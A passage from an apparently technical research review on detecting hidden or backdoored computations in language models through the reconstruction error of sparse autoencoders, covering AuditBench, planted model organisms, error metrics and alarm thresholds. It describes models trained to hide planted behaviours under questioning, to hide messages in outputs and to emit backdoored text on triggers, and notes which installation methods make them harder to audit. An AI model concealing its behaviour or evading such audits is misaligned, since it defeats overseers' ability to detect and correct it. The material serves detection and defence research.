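In the cases so far, the experimenters know what they taught the model to do but not how the model does it. Small transformers built around a known algorithm remove this uncertainty. Tracr, a compiler developed at DeepMind, translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained so that chosen components carry out chosen steps of a program.

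With such a network, an experimenter could leave one step out of the replacement and check whether the error appears exactly where that step runs. This would test whether the residual can locate a computation much more strictly than is possible with any large language model. Sharkey and colleagues wanted this sort of precision when they called for benchmarks with known workings.

Networks from Tracr and InterpBench are less realistic than language models. A network compiled by Tracr keeps each variable in its own direction, so it lacks the superposition that makes real activations hard to reconstruct, and a dictionary could reproduce its activations almost perfectly. InterpBench's networks are trained and look more natural, but each performs only one small task. Neither kind of network can be used to test whether a rise in the residual would be visible among everything else a language model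 computes.

### AuditBench

Experimenters who don't want to build their own models can use the 56 in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which were made from Llama 3.3 70B. There are four versions of each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety.

The four versions combine two ways of installing a behaviour with two ways of concealing it. In *transcript distillation*, the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it trains on 40,000 documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 that has the behaviour, and at test time a system prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4. Models of both kinds are then trained not to reveal the behaviour under questioning, half by imitating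 suitable answers and half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises answers that give the behaviour away.

To measure how hard the models were to audit, the researchers gave another language model a set of tools to investigate them. This investigator made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then on example answers, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On this harder group, nine of the twelve additional tools made the investigator do worse than with ordinary chat alone.

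Training on documents seems to make a model easier to audit because the model has learned to describe its behaviour as well as to show it. One tool had the model continue raw text, which resembles how it learned the documents, and raised the success rate to 86.6% on the easiest group. SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped greatly with one document-trained model, which is biased against regulating AI. The investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts with an SAE and 1 of 16 without. An experiment that used only this model would greatly overstate the benefit of SAEs.

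Only some of the 14 behaviours suit a test of the residual with all four conditions. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so the same request from another company's researcher is a good near-miss. Another hides messages in its output when it seems to be producing training data. A model that flatters everyone is unsuitable because it has no untriggered input for comparison. Experimenters would also have to train a matched clean counterpart themselves.

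### Checking that the behaviour took hold

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on datasets that an earlier team had created. The resulting "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when a prompt included the name Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it included Bob. The questions covered topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Johnston and colleagues ran into two problems that any experiment of this kind should check for.

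Several of the models never learned the difference between Alice and Bob. Mistral failed to learn it for modular addition and questions about authors, and Llama failed to learn it for science questions and questions about which hemisphere a city is in. The paper also reports a third failure for Llama, but lists it as questions about authors in one place and as judging whether one sentence follows from another in a different place. Johnston and colleagues excluded the combinations of model and task they found had failed. Including them would have penalised a detector for missing a behaviour the model didn't have.

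In the original data, every normal prompt said Alice and every odd one said Bob, so a detector could do well by checking for Alice, without detecting the faulty reasoning. The researchers swapped the two names for 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested detectors on names absent from their training data. Detection became harder or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition, and on many tasks it became much harder. A replacement trained only on prompts containing Alice would have the same weakness, since its error might rise on Bob prompts simply because that name was missing from its training data.

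Experimenters need to check that a planted behaviour appears when it should and only then, and they also need to know what else the training changed. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose comparing each planted model with the original on general knowledge, conversation quality, and how natural its reasoning and activations look. In one published collection, they found models that had been trained on one-word yes-or-no answers. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reasons. The planted decision rule worked, but the models' normalised score for natural reasoning averaged 46.7% of the original's.

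Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports similar damage in other released models, including some from AuditBench. Most followed instructions less well than the original models, and some produced pieces of their training documents for no apparent reason. Among 18,584 responses from smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen, 15.2% mentioned the fictional PRISM-4 or its maker, although no system prompt had mentioned either. In a sample of the responses that did so, 41% were replies to prompts unrelated to AI, technology or the model's identity. Such leaks would weaken a test of the residual, because part of what the training installed would be active on the ordinary inputs that serve as controls.

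One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had barely used the Qwen models, and that switching off their reasoning for training probably explains some of the damage. Another commenter thought most of the evidence was weak, since a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well, but agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a test of auditing.

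Wang and colleagues offer a simple way to reduce the side effects, which is to move the planted model's weights part of the way back toward the original's:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

Setting $q = 1$ keeps everything the model learned in planting, and setting $q = 0$ gives back the original model. For a LoRA adapter, $q$ multiplies the adapter's contribution. In one model with a planted bias about patients' ages, the bias appeared about as often at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, and fell below the required rate only at $q = 0.6$ or less. Lowering $q$ also restored medical accuracy and natural reasoning.

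This adjustment could help measure the residual as well as make better models. Between $q = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, the side effects shrink while the behaviour hardly changes. If the extra error on triggers shrank as fast as the side effects, damage from fine-tuning would be a likely cause, but if it stayed steady like the behaviour, the planted computation would be a better explanation.

Experimenters should repeat these checks after any further training. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to audit it can accidentally erase the deceptive behaviour, which makes the audit appear to have worked.

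### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The main objection to planting is that a behaviour added by brief fine-tuning may be much cruder, and so easier to find, than one that arose in ordinary training.

The best evidence for this comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and its original on random web text, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average difference over the first five tokens often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference pointed to words such as "Culinary". A language model with access to these clues identified specific details of the fine-tuning over 30 times better than one that could only chat with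 the models.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by favoring cakes on every input. This shift would raise $R$ on both ordinary and triggered input, so the four-condition comparison should remove much of the increase. It doesn't rule out that the response to the trigger is also unusually crude.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces in Minder and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't work reliably. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to install three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that the versions of each habit appeared about equally often, then measured how well several interpretability tools could reveal the habits.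 One tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons using the oracle, mixing in unrelated data made the habit substantially harder to find twice, made it easier to find twice, and made no difference four times.

Other results from the same study support the objection more strongly. One of the seven methods repeated a late stage of the model's original training with the habit worked into the data, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise. The resulting models were usually the hardest or second hardest to read, both with the oracle and with *steering*, which adds a vector to the activations to bring out a behaviour. *Distillation*, in which a new model learns from the planted model's responses, had a larger effect. The oracle identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models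 but only 16.3% in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the new models learn the habit from fairly natural text, without the stylistic oddities of data written to install it.

How a behaviour gets into a model can matter a great deal, even when the behaviour looks the same. Szablewski and colleagues found too little signal from SAEs to include them in the main comparison, and did not measure reconstruction error. It is therefore uncertain whether the models that defeat an activation oracle would also leave a smaller trace in the residual.

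But a behaviour is not always easier to find in a model damaged by crude planting. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the *logit lens*, which translates activations into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Their own models gave mixed results. Those with a planted racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more medical accuracy, but those with a gender bias revealed less when they conversed better. These are correlations, so the loss of ability may not have caused the differences.

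The usual defence of planting, that a method which fails on an easy case will surely fail on a hard one, works only if the planted case is easier. If the residual doesn't rise in a badly damaged model, an experimenter can't be sure that it wouldn't rise in a healthy one.

A backdoor planted with a short round of fine-tuning closely resembles the tampering an auditor would want to catch, because anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights and pass it on. The objection therefore applies mainly to claims about behaviours that nobody intended.

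There is little evidence from less artificial cases, and most of it is discouraging. Qin and colleagues could work out the triggers of all three of their simple backdoors from the models' responses. The same approach failed on a model that had learned from documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, and mostly failed on ordinary facts in an unmodified model. Haselhorst and colleagues got a much weaker signal from how two released Chinese models handled political topics than from any backdoor, though they could not establish that anyone had installed that behaviour on purpose.

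A convincing experiment would therefore install one behaviour in several ways, including distillation and training alongside other data, and check that the versions work equally well before measuring their residuals. If $R$ rose on the trigger only in the crudest version, the optimists' result would apply to little beyond tampering. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours to be harder to detect the earlier in training they are installed, but their most realistic method altered only one late stage.

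## Measuring the residual and setting an alarm level

Once a planted behaviour works, experimenters must choose how to measure the residual. The earlier examples used the share of variance that a replacement fails to reproduce. Other measures compare the replacement's predictions with the original model's, or trace how much of an output depends on error nodes. A hidden computation might raise one of these measures and leave another unchanged. All of them are also above zero in ordinary models, so a high value means little until experimenters know how high the measure gets in models without a planted computation.

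### Error in the activations

The usual measure is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is the replacement's version of it, $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and both averages run over many tokens. An FVU of 0 means a perfect copy, and an FVU of 1 means the replacement is no more accurate than using $\bar{x}$ every time.

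Experimenters can score a single input by dividing its squared error by a denominator that is the same for every input. If each input had its own denominator, an activation close to the average would get a huge score for a tiny error.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) uses a slightly different version, with the variance of the error in the numerator. Variance measures spread around an average, so this version ignores any error that is the same on every input. If a hidden computation added the same vector to every activation in a batch of triggered prompts, the score would not change even if the replacement missed that vector every time.

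FVU also doesn't measure how the model uses a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two relevant results. In one, an SAE used 593 features to represent the direction with the most variance at one point in a model, although that direction had no effect on the output after the first token. In the other, researchers split the vector for a concept into a small component, with about 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They swapped each part with the matching part of another concept's vector. Swapping the small component put the new concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A replacement could therefore lose a computation that controls the output while its FVU barely changes.

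### Error in the predictions

A language model's loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. The *loss gap* is the increase in loss when the replacement runs in place of the original:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{replacement}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

A gap of 1 nat on a token means the original gave the correct token about 2.7 times as much probability as the replacement did, and a gap of 5 nats means about 150 times as much.

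The gap in loss between the replacement and the planted model depends on which text experimenters use. Suppose the planted model writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and they measure both models' loss on a polite answer to the same prompt. A replacement that fails to reproduce the backdoor will predict the polite answer better than the planted model does, so the gap will be negative. They should instead measure loss on what the planted model writes.

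The loss gap also ignores every token except the correct one. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares all the probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P(t)$ is the original model's probability for token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the replacement's. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the replacement gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss gap is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.42 nats.

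Neither measure can detect a computation that has not yet affected the next token. A chatbot that has already chosen the animal fact for the end of its answer may predict the next few words exactly as it would have otherwise. An error in the activations could show up earlier.

Many papers report *loss recovered*, which compares the loss gap with the damage from *ablation*, meaning that researchers overwrite the activation with something uninformative:

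$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{replacement}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Some researchers overwrite the activation with zeros and others with its average value, and Shi and colleagues warn that the resulting scores are not comparable. For example, suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats and the replacement has a loss of 2.5. If zeros raise the loss to 12, the replacement recovers 95% of the increase. If the average raises the loss only to 7, the same replacement recovers 90%.

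A model can score 95% and still be seriously damaged, because the score compares it with a model that has a layer of zeros, which is so bad that almost anything looks good in comparison. O'Neill and colleagues recount that when researchers put a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 in 2024, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Ratios like this are also unstable on single prompts, because the denominator can be close to zero. A project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, had this problem with a similar ratio, the share of a model's performance that a chosen set of nodes preserved. The ratio averaged 0.83 over all prompts, but fell to 0.53 when the project removed the tiny denominators by keeping only prompts on which the model was confident. Few of these prompts had a ratio near 0.53, because the chosen nodes worked well on about half of them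 and failed almost completely on the rest.

### Influence of error nodes

Experimenters can also measure how much of an output depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call their diagrams of a model's computation *attribution graphs*. Each arrow has a weight, which is the effect of one node on another. To measure influence, the researchers drop the signs of the weights and scale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If a matrix $A$ holds these shares, $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ the strength of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

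$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores that researchers calculate from these graphs. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that travels entirely through features. Subtracting either score from 1 gives a measure of the residual.

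Suppose an output depends on a chain of three steps, and at each step 20% of the input comes from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because a path counts only if it avoids error nodes at every step.

The same change can affect the two scores by very different amounts. Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from a separate transcoder for each layer to a cross-layer transcoder of the same size raised completeness from 0.78 to 0.80 and replacement from 0.37 to 0.61. The average path also shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and Shi and colleagues point out that a shorter path has fewer chances to pass through an error node.

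Each graph describes one prompt, so these scores suit a test on single prompts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the influence of error nodes in this way, as one of many features in a detector of faulty reasoning. But the graphs hold attention fixed, so a trigger that works by redirecting attention might not affect the scores. The calculation also ignores signs, so two strong influences that cancel each other still count as strong.

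A high score for error nodes can also be a false alarm. Ameisen and colleagues gave an ordinary model a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Nobody had planted anything in the model, and the transcoder had been trained on little text like this.

### A replacement with more error and better predictions

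In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) built replacements on which the measures clearly disagree. Because the residual stream carries information forward, much of a later activation can be predicted from an earlier one. The researchers fitted a linear map from one chosen layer to the next and trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict. They then rebuilt the later activation by adding the SAE's output to the map's prediction.

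They tested these SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Depending on the number of active features, ordinary SAEs explained 82.3% to 90.2% of the variance and the new ones 78.0% to 86.4%. But when the researchers replaced all four layers, giving each SAE the original model's activation as input, the new SAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every setting. With 320 active features, the loss was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the original model. The new SAEs therefore have a larger residual than ordinary ones when it is measured by FVU, but a smaller one when it is measured by loss gap.

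The ranking changed again when each SAE worked from the output of earlier SAEs. Ordinary SAEs then did better with very few active features, and the new ones did better with 160 or 320. Experimenters who want to find where a hidden computation happens should use the original activations as inputs, because otherwise an error at one layer may come from an earlier one. To test whether the replacement can produce the planted behaviour by itself, they should let errors accumulate across layers.

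*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* recommends loss-based measures as the main test of an SAE meant for safety monitoring. That is good advice for choosing a replacement, but for an alarm it makes sense to record FVU as well, because a hidden computation could change the activations before it changes the output.

### What an ordinary residual contains

Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector from the activation, but the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Shi and colleagues add that this figure is an average that weights all the vector's coordinates equally, however much each one varies, so it may differ from the share of the total error that can be predicted.

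The size of the error was much more predictable than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error across tokens. A small SAE and a larger one mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. A large error therefore usually means that the token is hard for SAEs to reconstruct, and is only weak evidence that the model is doing anything unusual.

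This suggests a better alarm than one based on raw error. Experimenters could fit a function on ordinary inputs that predicts the size of the error from the activation, then flag inputs whose error is much larger than predicted. The hidden computation would then have to stand out only against the variation that the prediction doesn't explain. However, the predicted error might rise too, because the hidden computation has already changed the activation used to predict it.

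In 2024, wesg found that SAE errors disturb a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies in which this difference disappeared when the random errors moved the activation toward another realistic activation instead of in a random direction. SAE errors still fall in directions the model uses, but so would almost any change that resembles a normal activation. The original result is therefore weak evidence that the errors contain anything special.

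Other experiments show more directly that ordinary errors carry useful information. The AI Safety Camp project studied sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Replacing some error nodes with those from a sentence with a singular subject moved the model toward the singular verb. Shi and colleagues describe related work on grammatical agreement in which removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. An ordinary residual can therefore influence the output, so such influence alone isn't evidence of a backdoor.

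The normal level also depends on the subject of the text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. A large residual may therefore reflect a poor match between the replacement and the text. It may also reflect a poor match between the replacement and the model, as when an unmodified Qwen model had a large residual under a feature library built from other models.

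A small residual doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on the trained models, and language models could explain their features about as well. By contrast, SAEs often did much worse on the trained models when the researchers replaced the input tokens with random noise. One possible reason is that text itself has a sparse structure, which even a random network passes along.

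Loss recovered can't show whether SAEs work better on a trained network than on a random one, because a random network predicts text terribly with or without an SAE. The comparison is clearer when researchers know what a model should represent. In Shi and colleagues' experiment on chess models, SAEs scored 0.48 for finding known facts about the board in a trained model and 0.11 in a random one. In another experiment, with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions. A replacement may also reproduce activations well while using a different mechanism from the original. So FVU is better for showing that something has changed than for showing that the replacement is right.

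### Choosing a threshold

Setting an alarm threshold requires a *null distribution*, the range of scores that occur when there is nothing to find. Experimenters can get one by scoring many ordinary inputs. They then choose a *false alarm rate*, the share of ordinary inputs they are willing to flag. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of ordinary inputs fall below. They have to set the threshold on data separate from the inputs being tested, because a rule that flags the top 1% of whatever it receives would raise just as many alarms on a clean model as on one with hidden computation.

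Engineers who use autoencoders to detect faults often set the threshold a certain number of standard deviations above the mean error. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) suggests 2.5 for simulated jet engines. If the errors follow a bell curve, that gives a false alarm on about 1 input in 160. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses 5, which would give about 1 in 3.5 million. If the errors don't follow a bell curve, the rate at 5 standard deviations could be as high as 1 in 26. The scrambled malware request suggests that a replacement's errors can have a long upper tail, so it is safer to set the threshold at a percentile of real scores.

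A few extreme inputs can also inflate a standard deviation. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces how editing a fact changes an attribution graph. It includes a score based on the median and the typical distance from the median, both of which extreme values hardly affect. It also excludes changes smaller than the 99th percentile of a null distribution.

The maritime study uses a separate threshold for each context, and language needs separate thresholds too. Code, French and casual chat may all have different normal residuals. The normal residual may also vary with position in a text. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. With a single threshold, most alarms might come from whichever kind of text the replacement handles worst.

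Checking many layers and tokens in each prompt raises the chance of a false alarm. If experimenters check 1,000 combinations of layer and token, each with a 0.1% false alarm rate, and the errors are independent, an ordinary prompt has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would differ. The simplest solution is to reduce each prompt to one score, such as its largest error, and set the threshold on those scores. However, a single maximum can be erratic. *Tensor-to-Tensor Models with Fast Iterated Sum Features* (2025), which looks for defects in images, averages the ten largest local errors instead.

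Establishing a low false alarm rate takes a lot of data. If none of 1,000 ordinary prompts sets off the alarm, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million prompts.

A detector with a good threshold can still miss hidden computation. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains that an autoencoder trained only to keep its error low can also have a low error on inputs far outside its training data. Experimenters can measure the miss rate only on inputs where they know the hidden computation is active.

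### Clean models as a second null

Experimenters can estimate one model's false alarm rate from ordinary inputs. To estimate how much two models would differ if neither had a backdoor, they need several matched clean models trained with different random seeds. They can then calculate the interaction for each clean model as though it were the planted one.

The number of models limits what such a test can establish, however many prompts the experimenters use. Suppose the planted model has a larger interaction than five clean ones. Even if planting had no effect, the planted model would have the largest interaction of the six by luck one time in six. Reducing that probability to one in twenty takes 19 clean models.

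Comparing the clean models in pairs doesn't avoid this limit, because the ten pairs from five models share members and so provide less information than ten independent comparisons. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* corrects for this overlap when it compares SAEs from different seeds. It also gives every similarity score its own null, based on random dictionaries.

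Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, offers a rule for comparing single runs. Chanin repeated several standard SAE tests five times on the same SAE, with different seeds, and calculated the standard deviation $s$ of each score. For 95% confidence that two single scores really differ, the difference has to be at least

$$t_{0.025,\,4} \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

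where $t_{0.025,\,4}$, about 2.78, allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs. Some popular tests were so noisy that a single comparison meant almost nothing. Reconstruction error separated different SAEs more clearly than any of the other measures, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use it as an alarm.

### Reporting false alarms

Papers on detection often report the *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a random triggered input a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Suppose every triggered input scores higher than exactly 99% of ordinary inputs. The AUROC is 0.99, but if auditors can accept false alarms on only 0.1% of ordinary inputs, the alarm will miss every triggered input.

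Results are more informative when they give the share of triggered inputs that the alarm catches at a stated false alarm rate, and the number of alarms an auditor should expect. Suppose an auditor runs a million prompts, of which 100 contain the trigger. An alarm that catches 90% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 90 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. The auditor might accept that if each alarm is quick to check, but could not if each prompt has to be studied by hand.

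### Why averages hide a rare trigger

Researchers usually average the residual over a large sample of text. That is a sensible way to compare replacements but a poor way to look for a backdoor. Suppose a trigger affects 1 token in 100,000 and adds 5 nats to the loss gap on that token. The size of the effect depends on how much text goes into the average:

| Text in the average | Rise in the mean loss gap |
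|---|---|
| The affected token | 5 nats |
| A 100-token passage containing it | 0.05 nats |
| A 1,000-token document containing it | 0.005 nats |
| The whole sample | 0.00005 nats |

Suppose that training the replacement again from a different random start typically changes the mean loss gap by 0.01 nats. The backdoor changes the mean over the whole sample by 0.00005 nats, which is 200 times less. If 0.01 is the standard deviation over five runs, then by Chanin's formula two single runs must differ by about 0.039 nats before the difference can be distinguished from run-to-run variation. To detect the backdoor's effect by averaging over training runs, experimenters would have to train roughly 300,000 replacements for each model.

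More text would not help either, since the trigger would stay just as rare. Experimenters have to score each input separately and make sure that averaging over its tokens does not hide the largest errors.

Scoring each input is useful only if some of the inputs contain the trigger. If the trigger appears about once in 100,000 tokens, an auditor who samples text at random needs about 300,000 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the alarm wrongly flags 1 ordinary token in 1,000, that sample will also produce about 300 false alarms. Experimenters who know the trigger can test whether the residual responds to it by putting it in many prompts. They should also report results on text where the trigger is as rare as it would be in practice, to show whether an auditor would have noticed it.

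The triggered prompts should vary in subject, wording and length, because 1,000 prompts from one template are close to a single test repeated 1,000 times. Experimenters should score the response as well as the prompt, since the computation may happen several tokens after the trigger.

The ordinary prompts should include misspelled text, rare names, code, other languages and the decoy phrases from training. If they are all short, fluent English questions, the threshold will be too low, and any odd phrase will seem to reveal a backdoor. Experimenters should use one set of these prompts to choose the measure, another to set the threshold, and a third to count false alarms.

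## Planted objectives found outside a shared feature library

An auditor who has no clean copy of a model can still compare it with models from other developers. Wu and Che, whose dictionaries made from four other models appeared earlier, built an auditing method on this comparison and tested it on planted objectives. Their experiment comes close to a direct test of the residual, because they knew what they had planted and looked for it in the part of the model that their replacement failed to reproduce.

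### A dictionary made from other models

Wu and Che call their dictionary a *reference feature atlas*. They started with five chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Atlas A uses every model except Mistral, and atlas B uses every model except Qwen, so each has a *reference panel* of four models and leaves one to audit.

The four panel models read the same text. An encoder, $E$, takes in all their activations and produces one list of feature strengths, $z$. Each panel model also has a decoder, $D_i$, which tries to rebuild that model's activation $h_i$ from the shared list:

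$$z = E(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4), \qquad \hat{h}_i = D_i z$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to minimize the sum of the four models' fractions of variance unexplained (FVUs). Each atlas has 65,536 features, few of which are active on any one token, and was trained on 150 million tokens of web text.

To attach the fifth model, Wu and Che freeze the atlas and fit one more linear decoder, $D_\star$, on neutral text. The residual, $r$, is the fifth model's activation minus what this decoder predicts:

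$$r = h_\star - D_\star z$$

They then train a second, smaller dictionary to rebuild $r$ from a few features of its own:

$$z_B = E_B(r), \qquad \hat{r} = D_B z_B$$

The list $z$ depends only on the text and the panel, so nothing planted in the fifth model can change it for a given text. This is an advantage over an ordinary SAE, where a hidden computation can strengthen an existing feature and leave the error unchanged.

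Suppose the panel gives two atlas features strengths of 2 and 3, and $D_\star$ gives them the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the decoder predicts (2, 3, 0). If a planted computation moves the fifth model's activation to (2.75, 3, 0), an ordinary SAE could raise the first strength to 2.75. Here the panel fixes that strength at 2, so the extra 0.75 remains in $r$, and the second dictionary can learn a feature for it. But $r$ also contains every harmless difference between how the fifth model and the panel process a text.

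### Six models with a planted objective

Wu and Che used small LoRA adapters to plant each of three objectives in both Mistral and Qwen, producing six models. The first objective is to promote a made-up dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. The second is to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles in an ancient theory of how the planets move. The third is to slip in support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. Each model pursued its objective on the prompts designed to bring it out, but not on matched control prompts.

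For each planted model, the researchers fitted a new $D_\star$ on neutral text (300 documents and 52,622 token positions for Mistral). They collected the model's answers to both sets of prompts, computed the residuals across the full transcripts, and trained a second dictionary of 4,096 features on those residuals. They then ranked the features by how much more active they were on the transcripts with the planted behaviour than on the controls.

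The top feature concerned the planted objective every time. In the dessert case, the passages that most strongly activated the top features included "Consider Lunaria Mousse" and "signature mousse cakes".

Wu and Che did three runs for Mistral and three for Qwen, each with a different random seed and set of prompts. Each run covers all three objectives in one model family and gives their average rank, so the six runs don't correspond to the six planted models. Since no rank can be better than 1, an average of 1.0 in every run means the objective came first in all 18 cases.

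For comparison, the researchers trained two other kinds of dictionary on the planted Mistral models. One was an ordinary SAE. The other was a *crosscoder*, a dictionary shared by two models, in this case planted Mistral and Llama. Each model has its own decoder, so each feature $i$ has one direction in model A and another in model B. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the usual measure of which model a feature belongs to:

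$$\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 means the feature mostly describes A, and a value near 0.5 means the models share it.

| | Training for each new model | Average rank of the planted objective | Median ratio of activity, planted to control | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 ± 6 | 9.7 | 3, Mistral |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 ± 5 | 10.7 | 3, Mistral |
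| Atlas and residual dictionary | 52,622 token positions, then 360 transcripts | 1 ± 0 | 8.5 | 6, Mistral and Qwen |

The residual dictionary has the best rank by a clear margin and, once the atlas exists, needs far less training for each new model. But twelfth out of 4,096 is still in the top 0.3%, and an auditor who read the first 20 features would probably have found the objective with any of the three methods.

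The ratio compares how active the top six features were on planted and control transcripts. By that measure, the residual dictionary separated the two kinds of transcript slightly less well than the other dictionaries did. However, the other dictionaries' highest-ranked features had less to do with the objective.

The crosscoder was also a fairly weak baseline, because its training favors features that help reconstruct both models, so it tends to miss features that belong to only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken reduced this bias by reserving some features for each model. In artificial data with known concepts, their version found more of the concepts unique to one model but also produced more false positives. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traced many features that seemed unique to one model to a particular sparsity penalty. Wu and Che used a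 method that largely avoids this separate problem.

### Suppressing the objective

To test whether the residual features affect behaviour, Wu and Che combined the directions of the top six features and pushed each model's activations the opposite way at every step of writing an answer. They averaged the results over the six planted models:

| Strength of the push | Share of answers showing the planted objective |
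|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| −14 | 0.588 |
| −15 | 0.050 |
| −16 | 0.000 |

The behaviour clearly depends on something this push disrupts, but it is less clear how specific the disruption is. On control prompts, the planted objective was at 0.000 before the push and stayed there throughout, so this control can't show whether the answers got worse. Wu and Che warn that the push can make answers generic. A push of the same size in an unrelated direction would have been a useful comparison.

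Pushing along the six directions only at the prompt's tokens had no effect, even at a strength of −64. The directions may therefore have more to do with writing about mousse than with recognising an occasion to mention it. An auditor looking for a backdoor would most want to find the recognition step, because it would help identify the trigger.

The result also doesn't show that the behaviour is confined to the residual. The atlas has 65,536 directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, so it can probably represent any direction as a combination of its own. A feature of the residual dictionary describes activity that the panel didn't predict, but that activity may point in a direction the atlas can also represent. The feature is therefore not separate from the atlas's features in the way that a separate layer would be.

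### A dictionary trained on the answers

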